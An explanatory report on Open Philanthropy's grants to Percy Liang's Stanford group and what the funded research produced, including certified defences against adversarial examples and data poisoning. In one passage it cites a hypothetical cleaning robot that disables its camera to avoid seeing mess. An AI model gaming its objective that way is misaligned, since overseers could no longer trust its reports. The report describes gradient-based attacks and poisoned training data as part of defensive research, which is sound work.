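# Open Philanthropy's grants to Percy Liang's Stanford group and the group's move into evaluating foundation models

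## Percy Liang's group and AI safety funding before 2017

Percy Liang is an American computer scientist who runs a machine learning group at Stanford University. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, made a grant for Liang and a few graduate students to work on AI safety, research into keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. At the time the group mostly worked on getting computers to understand ordinary English, and it was increasingly interested in why such systems fail. It later moved into testing and building *foundation models*, a term it introduced in 2021 for models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. It also argued for open models. A model is *open-weight* if anyone can download its trained parameters, though its data and code may be secret.

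Grantmakers use the term *counterfactual impact* for the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. If a professor would have written the same papers on government money, a safety funder who pays for them has very little counterfactual impact, however good the papers are. An estimate of how much safety funding changed the work of Liang's group has to start before 2017, because Liang already had safety funding by then.

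Two technical terms recur in the early work. *Robustness* is how well a model keeps performing when its inputs are altered or differ from its training data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, dictation software trained on clean recordings may work well at a quiet desk and badly in a moving car, even with the same speaker and words. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described this failure in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, drawing on their experience of training speech recognisers. They were worried because the software often assigned high confidence to its wrong transcripts, so users had no warning of the errors.

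### A language researcher

Liang earned an undergraduate degree from MIT in 2004 and a doctorate from Berkeley in 2011, according to Stanford University. Liang's honours by 2016 included a Sloan fellowship, a National Science Foundation early-career award and the Computers and Thought Award, a prize for young AI researchers, all listed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Percy Liang*. None of these was for safety work. Liang specialised in semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can execute. For example, "area of Ohio" becomes something like area(OH), and a database returns the number.

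Training such a parser used to require people to write out the formal expression for every example sentence, which is expensive. In 2011 Liang, with Michael Jordan and Dan Klein, trained one from questions and answers alone. Answers are a weaker signal because different expressions can produce the same one. For example, 44825 is both the area of Ohio in square miles and the zip code of a place called Chatfield, so the learning algorithm has to work out which expression produced the answer. The 2011 system still reached 91.1% precision and recall on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography.

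The group's most visible product before 2017 was *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a test made up of 107,785 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. Liang was the paper's senior author. The researchers paid crowdworkers $9 an hour to write up to five questions per paragraph, and disabled copy and paste so that the questions would not simply repeat the text. Every answer is a stretch of words from the passage. For a passage stating that precipitation "falls under gravity", one question is what causes precipitation to fall. To answer "gravity", a system has to interpret "under" as indicating cause rather than location.

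Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers with F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Their own best model got 51.0% and people got 86.8%. Other groups soon closed most of that gap. Four months after the release a neural network had reached 70.3%, and by the time *NewsQA* (2016), a competing dataset, came out late that year, the best published score was 77.8%. *NewsQA* also reported a human score on SQuAD of only 80.7%, measured by a different method, which would have put the best system within three points of people. The remaining gap therefore depended a good deal on how human performance was measured. Still, a professor who can publish a test in June and have other laboratories competing on it by autumn has real influence over what a field works on, which is useful to a funder who wants to change the field's priorities.

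### Safety money in 2015

AI safety initially had very little funding. In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), AI Impacts estimated that two organisations did almost all the work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. These were the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. The estimated total rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, with a rough guess of $10.5 million for 2017.

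These numbers are rough. They assume every industry researcher costs $300,000 a year, and they include only projects that their own researchers or others in the field identified as AI safety. They exclude mainstream research on verification or transparency done for other reasons. A reliability paper from a group like Liang's would therefore probably have counted only if a safety funder had funded it, and some of the apparent growth may come from relabeling existing kinds of work as AI safety.

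Most of the new academic money came through one programme. In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and the institute invited research proposals. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 won a total of about $7 million, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. One of the winning projects was Liang's "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness". Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, gives its recommended amount as $255,160, less than 4% of the total.

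Liang's proposal first addressed an unstated assumption in most machine learning, that a model will be used in conditions like those it was trained in. The group would use minimax optimisation to choose the model with the best worst-case result across a family of possible conditions, rather than fit a model to one expected set. Liang also objected that algorithms learn to reproduce outputs without capturing the reasons for them, so a driving system might pass its validation tests and still miss the human values behind the desired behaviour. To address this, he proposed statistical methods for inferring the hidden process behind the data. Finally, the group would build checks that run while a system is operating, detect when its assumptions have failed and trigger a fallback.

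Open Philanthropy, then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already contributed to this pool. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that staff read the applications, decided that good ones would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total. Liang's project may or may not have been funded because of the extra money. The group therefore had safety funding before Open Philanthropy's own grant to Stanford, but that earlier funding was not wholly independent of Open Philanthropy.

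### What the first grant produced

Kumar lists two papers under the grant, both from 2016. In an interview for the same page, Liang explained the motive for the first by saying that if someone asks a system how many painkillers to take, "I don't know" is better than a wrong number. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) built a parser on that principle in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, and they thank the Future of Life Institute in the acknowledgements.

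Their method considers every mapping from words to meanings that fits the training examples. If all of those mappings give the same output for a new sentence, the parser returns it. Otherwise, it abstains. Suppose the training data include "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", but not "area of Ohio". The parser can work out the missing meaning by subtracting "cities in Iowa" from "cities in Ohio" and adding "area of Iowa". Every consistent mapping must give the same result. Khani and colleagues proved that comparing two suitably random consistent mappings is enough, with probability 1, so the parser doesn't have to check infinitely many.

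On GeoQuery the parser made no mistakes and recovered the full formal expression for 59% of the test questions. Liang's 2011 system reached 91.1%. The older systems used more hand-built features, so the two numbers are not quite comparable, but they give a fair idea of how many answers the parser gives up to avoid mistakes. Its guarantee against mistakes also holds only if the true mapping is among the candidates, which was false for the real data. The lack of mistakes on GeoQuery is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the parser would make none on another dataset.

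Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, took on the problem of measuring a model's error in new conditions when nobody has labelled the new data. Suppose an input has three parts that give separate evidence about the right label, say the picture, sound and caption of a video clip. If all three point to "dog", the answer is probably right, and if they scatter, it is probably wrong. The formal requirement is that the parts be independent once the true label $y$ is fixed, so that the model's scores on them, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, satisfy equations such as

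$$\mathbf{E}[f_1 f_2 \mid y] = \mathbf{E}[f_1 \mid y]\,\mathbf{E}[f_2 \mid y].$$

Steinhardt and Liang could then solve for the error from averages over unlabelled data, however much the training data differed from the new data.

The independence assumption can fail. For example, people write the digit 4 in more than one way, and each style creates correlations between parts of an image (the paper has an extension for this case). No method of this kind can detect that two labels have swapped meanings.

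### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Jacob Steinhardt, Liang's student and co-author on the risk estimation paper, also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI and Berkeley. Both papers came out in June 2016. Much public discussion of AI risk then concerned hypothetical superintelligent machines, and Amodei and colleagues thought this focus led to imprecise speculation. They wrote instead about accidents, in which a designer had an objective in mind but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected.

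"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorted accidents by where the design went wrong, using an imaginary cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess. Its owners might be unable to check its decisions often enough, or it might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might also fail under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those it was trained in. Harsh cleaning materials that worked on a factory floor could do damage in an office, and a robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap.

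For a model trained on data from a distribution $p_0$ and used on data from another, $p^*$, Amodei and colleagues asked for two things. It should often do well on $p^*$, and it should detect when it is doing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The standard statistical remedy assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, while the relation between input and answer stays fixed:

$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x).$$

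One can then reweight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. If elderly patients are three times as common at the new hospital as in the training data, each elderly patient in the training data counts three times. The weights become very large when the two populations barely overlap. Nobody can test the assumption without labels from the new hospital, so reweighting can fail without warning, just as the original model can. Amodei and colleagues discussed unsupervised risk estimation, the problem Steinhardt and Liang were working on, as one way to avoid this difficulty.

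Statisticians had already studied distribution shift, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged a large existing literature. Liang's 2015 proposal had also treated it as a safety problem, and in August 2015 GiveWell named "robustness to context changes" among the research directions that Open Philanthropy found promising. Amodei and colleagues added an argument about harm that a machine learning researcher could accept without holding any view on superintelligence. For example, a classifier that gives a confident wrong diagnosis keeps the case from reaching a doctor, and an autonomous agent that misreads demand could overload a power grid.

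*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the list of problems to introduce the subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) treats it as a commonly cited taxonomy, but also matches three of its problems to real cases to find what such frameworks miss.

The agreement between Liang's proposal, the funder's priorities and the 2016 paper may not reflect three independent judgements, though, because the circle of people involved was small. Dario Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy review the 2015 applications. Daniel Dewey, who helped run that competition, later investigated the 2017 grant to Liang.

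### Why a safety funder would want a professor

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky set out Open Philanthropy's case for working on AI risk in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the people worried about AI risk and the people with long experience of machine learning were mostly different people, and that academic culture gave experienced researchers little reason to work on the risks. Funding research without the support of leading researchers could backfire by teaching the field to take the subject less seriously. His staff had talked to 25 AI researchers, about three-quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior people in private laboratories. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, although a few prominent researchers whom they suspected of scepticism declined to talk. Most of the others they interviewed had not thought much about the subject.

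An established professor helps with this because colleagues already read the professor's papers, but Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in students. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, described a chicken-and-egg problem in which a research field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on the topic, and workshops where they meet. Machine learning departments already had people with the right skills, so Dewey thought funding there could have a direct and fairly quick effect. Kumar lists Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, a workshop Dewey praised, among those under Liang's 2015 grant.

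A good objection is that this work might have happened without safety funding. Dewey reported that some researchers expected the alignment problem, getting AI systems to do what their operators intend, to be solved in the ordinary course of making AI useful. That argument seems especially strong for robustness, because any company selling dictation software wants it to work in cars. Khani and colleagues thanked the National Science Foundation as well as the Future of Life Institute, and GiveWell had conceded in 2015 that some of the winning projects would probably have found money elsewhere. GiveWell replied that the indirect benefits to the community and the field mattered too.

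That reply relies mostly on people, whose careers are harder to credit to a grant than papers are. Steinhardt was already part of the safety field before Open Philanthropy gave Liang's group a grant of its own, and had won $88,050 from the Future of Life Institute in 2015 for a summer education programme. This weakens what would otherwise be an ideal example of the pipeline, a Stanford doctoral student who helped write the field's best-known list of problems.

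## What Open Philanthropy paid for at Stanford

Open Philanthropy began supporting Liang's group in March 2017 with $25,000 to cover the time needed for a grant application. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*, the money let Liang participate fully in the review of a much larger grant. Open Philanthropy made that grant in May, then at least three more for work that Liang led.

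Two of the later grants funded tests of AI systems. One funded Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which runs many language models through the same tests. The other funded a benchmark, or standard test, for AI *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer.

| Date | Recipient at Stanford | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
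| March 2017 | Liang | $25,000 | Not stated | Time to take part in the review of a larger grant |
| May 2017 | Liang and about three graduate students | $1,337,600 | Four years, from July 2017 | Research on AI safety and alignment |
| November 2021 | Research led by Liang | $1,500,000 | Three years | Research on AI safety and alignment |
| April 2023 | HELM, led by Liang | $250,000 | Not stated | One additional engineer |
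| July 2024 | Project led by Liang | $2,937,000 | Not stated | Benchmark of the cybersecurity abilities of AI agents |

The five awards total $6.05 million. Slightly more than half was for testing models, and all the testing money came in 2023 and 2024. None of the awards' stated purposes was to build or release open models.

### The case for the 2017 grant

Before deciding on the main grant, Open Philanthropy asked Liang to explain which problems he wanted to work on, why they mattered and how he might make progress. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) lists four topics, some of which Liang planned to start with.

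- **Adversarial attacks.** An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. A few altered pixels might make a model read a 3 as an 8, while a person sees no difference.
- **Verification.** Liang wanted to check that the code of a machine learning system correctly implements the intended method. Mistakes of this kind can go unnoticed because a model with a bug in its training code often still learns, only less well.
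- **Calibration.** A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them are right.
- **Supervision in language.** People would tell a system its goals through dialogue, in English or in a specially designed language. This was close to Liang's earlier work on semantic parsing.

The first three items on the list continue the themes of Liang's 2015 project for the Future of Life Institute. The list does not include comparing commercial language models, which later took up much of the group's effort.

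Liang favored these topics because he thought researchers could make progress on them and confirm it with experiments. He also thought the general principles they found were reasonably likely to matter for catastrophic risks from advanced AI, although that would be much harder to check. He expected the work to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning relates to those risks, which might bring more and better researchers to the subject. Open Philanthropy had similar aims for a series of grants to leading AI researchers. It wanted to train younger researchers, make technical progress and establish AI safety as a research field.

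The grant came to $334,400 a year, which was large by the standards of AI safety. It was about 3% of AI Impacts' rough guess at what the whole field spent in 2017. Divided among three students, the money works out to roughly $111,000 a year each, if none of it paid for Liang's own time. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the agenda.

Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems and approaches were the most promising, and attributed much of this to differing intuitions. It could easily imagine coming to agree with him, because he had already persuaded Dewey, its programme officer, that a line of research Dewey had doubted was likely to be useful. So Open Philanthropy left the agenda fairly open and planned to work through the disagreements over time, in discussions that would include its technical advisers and other grantees. It was highly confident that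 Liang understood and shared its interests and values.

This seems a reasonable way to fund a young field, where the funder may be no better than the researcher at guessing which research direction is best. But it makes the grant harder to assess, because almost any good paper on reliable machine learning would fit such an open agenda.

Two technical advisers reviewed the proposal and both recommended the grant, though they disagreed with Liang and with each other about the value of some parts. Open Philanthropy did not name the advisers or disclose any personal ties between them and Liang's group. Such ties would not be surprising in a field this small, and outsiders can't tell how independent the reviews were without the advisers' names. Stanford staff also read Open Philanthropy's account of the grant before it came out, so the published reservations may be milder than the private ones.

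Open Philanthropy planned a detailed check-in about every six months and, if both sides had time, an informal talk about once a month. It would ask how the research was going, whether the team's views or priorities had changed, and whether it could help in other ways. At the end of the four years, it would decide whether to renew the grant after considering its advisers' evaluation of the work, Liang's proposed next steps, and how well the programme had brought students into the field.

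These are sensible criteria for judging a research group, but they don't include an estimate of what the group would have done without the grant. Even excellent results on all of them wouldn't show how much difference the grant made.

### The renewal and the grants for testing

Open Philanthropy renewed its support in November 2021, four months after the first grant ended. The new grant was $500,000 a year, 50% more per year than the old one. Open Philanthropy hoped the grant would speed up progress on technical problems and help build a pipeline of younger alignment researchers. Its short announcement included no results from the first four years, such as a list of papers, a count of students who had gone into safety research, or the advisers' evaluation.

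The renewal is therefore the main public sign of what Open Philanthropy thought of the work. It is some evidence of quality, since the 2017 plan required the advisers to evaluate the research before any renewal. But Open Philanthropy had written in 2017 that it was optimistic about renewing, and that the most likely reason not to would be Liang deciding that alignment research didn't suit him or his students. So the renewal is good evidence that Liang still wanted to do this research, but weaker evidence of how much it had achieved.

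The later grants were much more specific. Open Philanthropy said the HELM grant would support an additional engineer on a project that tests the capabilities, safety and fairness of language models. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Language Model Evaluations* (2023) gives the award date as April 2023. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and has been Open Philanthropy's main funder. Because the grant added an engineer to an existing project, it accounts for some of HELM's growth but not for its creation.

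The largest award came about differently, when Open Philanthropy asked researchers to propose benchmarks that would test agents on consequential real-world tasks and chose Liang's cybersecurity project. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2024) describes the purpose more bluntly, as benchmarking "cyberoffense capabilities".

Liang largely chose the subject in 2017, but in 2024 the funder had decided what sort of test it wanted before his project won the money. That makes it easier to credit the funder with the 2024 subject, though Liang's group might still have built a cybersecurity benchmark with other funding.

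### Grants to other Stanford researchers

Stanford University was also the formal recipient of Open Philanthropy grants unrelated to Liang's projects. The main ones for named researchers are listed below.

| Recipient | Amount | Term | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tatsunori Hashimoto | $880,000 | Two years | Testing how well AI agents generate ideas for machine learning research | Open Philanthropy |
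| Christopher Potts | $743,500 | Not stated | Interpretability, the study of how models work internally | Good Ventures |
| Dimitris Tsipras | $330,792 | Three years | Early-career research on adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| Clark Barrett and Scott Viteri | $153,820 | Not stated | AI alignment research | Open Philanthropy |
| Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr | $100,000 | Not stated | Machine learning security | Open Philanthropy |

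One reason Open Philanthropy gave for its gift to Boneh, a professor, and Tramèr, his doctoral student, was that security researchers look for a model's worst-case behaviour. It thought this was a promising way to make sure that models do the right thing in general, including in cases nobody has tested. It also rated Tramèr's work as excellent. It expected more funding for subjects like this one to move the field in a good direction, and called the gift "a small nudge". On that theory, the gift could succeed by making the subject a little more attractive to researchers, even if no particular paper depended on the money.

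Open Philanthropy also made smaller grants. It gave $78,000 to the AI Index, which collects data about artificial intelligence (Open Philanthropy, 2021), $120,000 towards a workshop on the economic and social effects of advanced AI, and $6,771 for a workshop on machine learning and computer security. Longterm Wiki, a website that reproduces the funder's grant data, lists $6,500 in January 2020 for an AI safety seminar led by Dorsa Sadigh.

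The nine grants to people and projects outside Liang's group total about $2.4 million. Crediting every Stanford entry in the grants database to Liang would overstate his group's funding by about 40%. The true error would be larger, because Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) also lists Hashimoto and Chelsea Finn of Stanford among the recipients of a $14.5 million round, but does not give their individual amounts.

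### Tying a paper to a grant

Researchers usually thank their funders in a short note at the end of a paper, which outsiders can use to connect grants with results. They can look for the funder's name, check whether the note links it to the whole project or to one author, and compare the paper's date and subject with the grant's. If all of these match, the grant likely contributed.

In 2019 the group used unlabelled pictures to train image classifiers that were harder to fool. The paper's acknowledgements list six funders. One author had a Stanford fellowship. Aditi Raghunathan, a doctoral student, had a Google fellowship and an Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship. Liang had an Open Philanthropy award, and a fourth author had money from the National Science Foundation, the Sloan Foundation and the US Office of Naval Research.

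The date falls within the 2017 grant's four years, and adversarial attacks were on Liang's list of topics, so the grant very probably helped pay for this research. The note doesn't give the amount, which could have covered a few weeks of Liang's time or a large part of the project. Open Philanthropy also paid for Raghunathan's fellowship, through a different programme, so that money belongs in a total for the funder but not in a total for Liang's grant.

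An acknowledgement also can't show what would have happened without the money. Three other teams were independently studying how to use unlabelled data against adversarial attacks at about the same time, and one reached comparable results on the same set of images. If Liang's group had never started this work, the field would probably have learned the main lesson within months. The group's own contribution would then be whatever the other teams lacked, including its proofs that some of its classifiers withstand every attack up to a given size.

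In 2017, Liang and Steinhardt credited a grant from the Open Philanthropy Project with partly supporting their work on attackers who tamper with training data. The four-year grant only began that July, so some of the research may well have come first. The credit doesn't specify which grant, so it might also refer to the planning grant.

A missing credit is even harder to interpret. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 preprint by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, proposes a way to prove limits on the damage an attacker can do. This is the kind of problem Liang told Open Philanthropy he would study, but the preprint names no funder. Later in 2018 the same three researchers extended this work to deeper networks and thanked both Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. It would be odd if the grant had supported the second paper but contributed nothing to the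 first. So counting only the papers that credit the grant would probably miss some of what it paid for, and counting each of those papers in full would overstate its contribution.

### Other money for the same research

The 2017 grant was about five times the size of Liang's Future of Life Institute award, so it allowed for more safety research. But it was far from the only support available. Steinhardt, the student most closely associated with the safety field, had fellowships from the Hertz Foundation and the National Science Foundation while working on the 2017 and 2018 papers. Outside fellowships give a student some freedom to choose a subject, whatever the professor's grants are for. The grant may still have helped such students by giving them colleagues who worked on related problems.

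Much more government money arrived in October 2018. UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes a National Science Foundation award to a university consortium that included Stanford. The researchers would study defences against adversarial inputs, measure how robust those defences were, and develop training methods that attackers couldn't manipulate. UVA Security Research Group's *Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* names Liang and Boneh as the Stanford members and gives the term as five years.

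If the seven lead researchers had split the $10 million equally, Liang would have received about $286,000 a year, not far below the $334,400 a year from Open Philanthropy. The actual split may have been quite different. Within about fifteen months of the start of the safety grant, the US government was willing to fund Liang, among others, to research the first of the grant's four topics.

This suggests that Open Philanthropy's funding made less difference to the adversarial robustness work. Raghunathan and colleagues also acknowledged that Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had independently found another way to train networks with provable limits on an attacker's success. With government money available and at least one other team working on the same problem, similar results would probably have appeared without Open Philanthropy.

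The grant may still have made a difference. Open Philanthropy's money came more than a year before the government's, and may have helped the group build the record that made Liang an obvious choice for the new centre. Calibration and giving goals to machines in ordinary language also did not clearly fit the centre's focus on security, so that work may have depended more on a funder that cared about it for safety reasons. My best guess is that the grant made the adversarial work happen somewhat earlier and on a larger scale.

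Open Philanthropy also wanted to bring students into the field, and its later grants offer some evidence of whether it succeeded. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records $1,111,000 over three years for Steinhardt, as a professor at Berkeley, to fund his own students. Raghunathan received $87,829 from Open Philanthropy for postdoctoral research at Berkeley, and later $343,235 over three years as a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Robin Jia, who had worked with Liang on fooling systems that answer questions about a text, received $320,000 over three years at the University of Southern California, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2021).

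These grants total about $1.86 million, more than the 2017 grant to Liang. Three young professors with students of their own is a good result for a programme meant to train researchers. However, Open Philanthropy picked all three, so the grants show that it liked what came out of Liang's group but are little evidence of what anyone else thought. Steinhardt had also been working on AI safety before the 2017 grant. Raghunathan is a stronger example, since she was a student in the group during the grant and continued working on adversarial robustness afterwards, but she also had a separate fellowship from Open Philanthropy.

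## Proving that a model resists adversarial examples

Adversarial attacks were the first topic on the list Liang gave Open Philanthropy in 2017. Researchers had already proposed many defences and shown that they stopped known attacks, but others kept designing new attacks that defeated them. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports that one defence, which transformed images before classifying them, lasted five days. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that tailored attacks later defeated more than 50 defences from leading machine learning venues.

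Many of these failures had the same cause. Attackers usually search for adversarial examples by following the gradient, which measures how much the model's output changes as each pixel changes. A defence can make the gradient useless near the original image without removing the adversarial examples. The usual attack then finds nothing, and the model looks safe. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that came without proofs, all from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect.

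A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attack of a stated size, including ones nobody has invented yet, can push a model's error above a stated bound. The bound may be higher than the error any such attack could cause, because the proof has to cover every possibility that can't be ruled out.

### The linear case

For a linear model the proof takes one line. Suppose the model computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. If an attacker may move each input by at most $e$, the score changes by at most

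$$e \sum_i |w_i|.$$

With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, inputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, and $b = -0.5$, the score is 0.6 and the absolute weights add up to 3.5. If $e = 0.1$, the score can fall by at most 0.35, to 0.25, so the answer stays "yes" whatever the attacker does. If $e = 0.2$, it can fall by 0.7, and an attacker who moves every input by 0.2 in the direction that lowers the score gets a score of −0.1. The bound is exact because the attacker can always reach it.

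Changes too small to see can do so much damage because the sum of the absolute weights can be large even when each weight is small. For an image of 784 pixels, weights that average 0.1 in absolute value add up to 78.4. Changing each pixel by 0.1 can then move the score by nearly 8.

### A certificate for a small neural network

Raghunathan and colleagues extended this idea to neural networks in "Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples". Their network classified images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each of its 500 hidden units took a weighted sum of the image's 784 pixels and applied a simple function to it, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A second set of weights combined the units' outputs into a score for each digit, and the digit with the highest score was the network's prediction.

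Let $f(x)$ be the score of some wrong digit minus the score of the right one, so that an attack succeeds when it makes $f$ positive. Then

$$f(x) = v^\top \sigma(Wx),$$

where $W$ holds the first set of weights, $\sigma$ is the function each unit applies, and $v$ is the difference between the second-layer weights of the two digits.

In a linear model the gradient is just the weights, and it is the same everywhere. In a neural network it changes from image to image, so a small gradient at the original image proves nothing about the images nearby. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore bounded it over every image the attacker could reach:

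$$f(\tilde{x}) \le f(x) + \epsilon \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \|\nabla f(x')\|_1.$$

Here $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of images with every pixel within $\epsilon$ of the original, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, as in the linear case. Computing this maximum exactly is intractable in general, so they relaxed the problem twice. Each relaxation can raise the bound but never lower it, so the proof remains valid.

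The first relaxation concerns the hidden units. An image affects the gradient only through the slope of each unit's function, which lies between 0 and 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let the slopes $s$ take any values in that range, even combinations that no real image produces. The maximum becomes

$$\max_{s \in [0,1]^m,\; t \in [-1,1]^d} t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s,$$

where $m$ is the number of units, $d$ the number of pixels, and $t$ supplies the signs that turn a plain sum into a sum of absolute values.

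A network with two units shows how this can loosen the bound. Suppose one unit computes $\max(x, 0)$, the other computes $\max(-x, 0)$, and the output is the first minus the second. The output always equals $x$, so changing $x$ by $\epsilon$ changes the output by $\epsilon$. But the relaxed problem lets both units be active at once, which never happens for a nonzero $x$, so it gives a bound of $2\epsilon$.

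The new maximum is still hard to compute. It resembles MAXCUT, the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. MAXCUT has a well-known approximation from 1995, and Raghunathan and colleagues adapted it. They put the number 1, the signs $t$ and a rescaled $s$ into one vector $y$, and wrote the quantity to be maximised in terms of the matrix $P = yy^\top$, which holds every product of two entries of $y$. Any such matrix has diagonal entries of at most 1 and is positive semidefinite, meaning that $z^\top P z$ is never negative for any vector $z$. They kept those two conditions and dropped the requirement that $P$ come from a single vector. What remains is a *semidefinite program*, a type of problem that standard software can solve to its true maximum:

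$$f(\tilde{x}) \le f(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{4} \max_{P} \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} P_{ij}.$$

Here $P$ may be any matrix that meets the two conditions, and the matrix $M$ contains only the network's weights. If the right-hand side is negative for all nine wrong digits, no attack of size $\epsilon$ can change the answer for that image. Because the maximum doesn't depend on the image, the researchers had to solve only one program for each of the 45 pairs of digits. That took about eight hours per network.

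### Training against the bound

The bound was too loose to be useful on networks trained in the ordinary way, so Raghunathan and colleagues added it to the training objective so that training would shrink it. Solving semidefinite programs at every step would have been far too slow, but duality, a standard result, turns the maximum over $P$ into a minimum over new variables $c$. Any choice of $c$ then gives a valid upper bound. The training procedure adjusts $c$ together with the weights, and the final values give a certificate almost as good as the one from solving the programs in full.

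The usual alternative is *adversarial training*, in which a model learns from attacked images. It minimises the damage from attacks that the training procedure can find, which is only a lower bound on the worst case, so training can produce weights that merely make attacks hard to find. An upper bound can only overestimate the worst-case damage. Weights with a loose bound therefore look worse than they are, and training tends to avoid them.

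The resulting network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images. No attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, can raise its error above 35%. A strong known attack raised the error to about 15%, so the worst case lay between about 15% and 35%.

An error rate of 35% on handwritten digits is too high to be useful in practice, and the method wasn't clearly the best of its kind even then. Kolter and Wong independently developed a method based on linear programs that certified an error rate of at most 26% for a network of the same design, and it also worked on deeper networks. Each method gave an informative bound only for a network trained to suit it, and when each was applied to the other's network, the bounds were 93% and 99%.

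Raghunathan and colleagues thanked both the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy in the version published at ICLR. The preprint lacked a credit, so tracing grants through preprints alone can overlook funders.

### Deeper networks

The follow-up on semidefinite relaxations, which credits the same two funders, removed the limit to one hidden layer. It starts from the observation that $z = \max(x, 0)$ is equivalent to three conditions:

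$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge x, \qquad z(z - x) = 0.$$

If $x$ is −3, the last condition allows $z$ to be 0 or −3, and the first rules out −3. If $x$ is 2, the last condition allows 0 or 2, and the second rules out 0. The only difficulty is a product of two variables, which the matrix trick can handle. The researchers could repeat the conditions for any number of layers. The new program also handles hidden units jointly, whereas the linear programs treat each one separately.

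Raghunathan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 MNIST images, again with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

| Network | Error under a known attack | Best bound from the older methods | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the first semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 20% |
| Trained against Kolter and Wong's linear bound | 18% | 22% | 20% |
| Four layers, adversarial training only | 9% | 100% | 18% |

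The top row uses the network from the earlier paper, so most of the gap between 15% and 35% came from a loose proof rather than a weak network. The bottom row matters more because its network was not trained with any certificate in mind.

The new program was slow because it had to be solved separately for each image, which took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor. At that rate, certifying 1,000 small grey digits on one machine takes more than two weeks. The bound also tends to loosen with depth. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, proved that the bound is exact for a single hidden layer under mild assumptions and explained why it is usually loose for several.

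### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also add examples to the data that a model is trained on. If the model learns from a review site, anyone who can open an account there can do this. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much harm such an attacker could do if the defender removes outliers before training. The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy also partly funded this work.

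In their model the attacker sees all $n$ clean examples and adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned ones. The defender keeps only points in an allowed region $F$, for example those close enough to the centre of their class. The worst average loss is then at most roughly

$$\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y) \right],$$

where $L(\theta; D_c)$ is the total loss of model $\theta$ on the clean data and $\ell$ is the loss on one point. An algorithm computes this by alternating between two steps. It finds the allowed point that hurts the current model most, then updates the model to cope with it. The list of harmful points is itself an attack, so the procedure gives both a limit on the damage and an example of how close an attacker can get.

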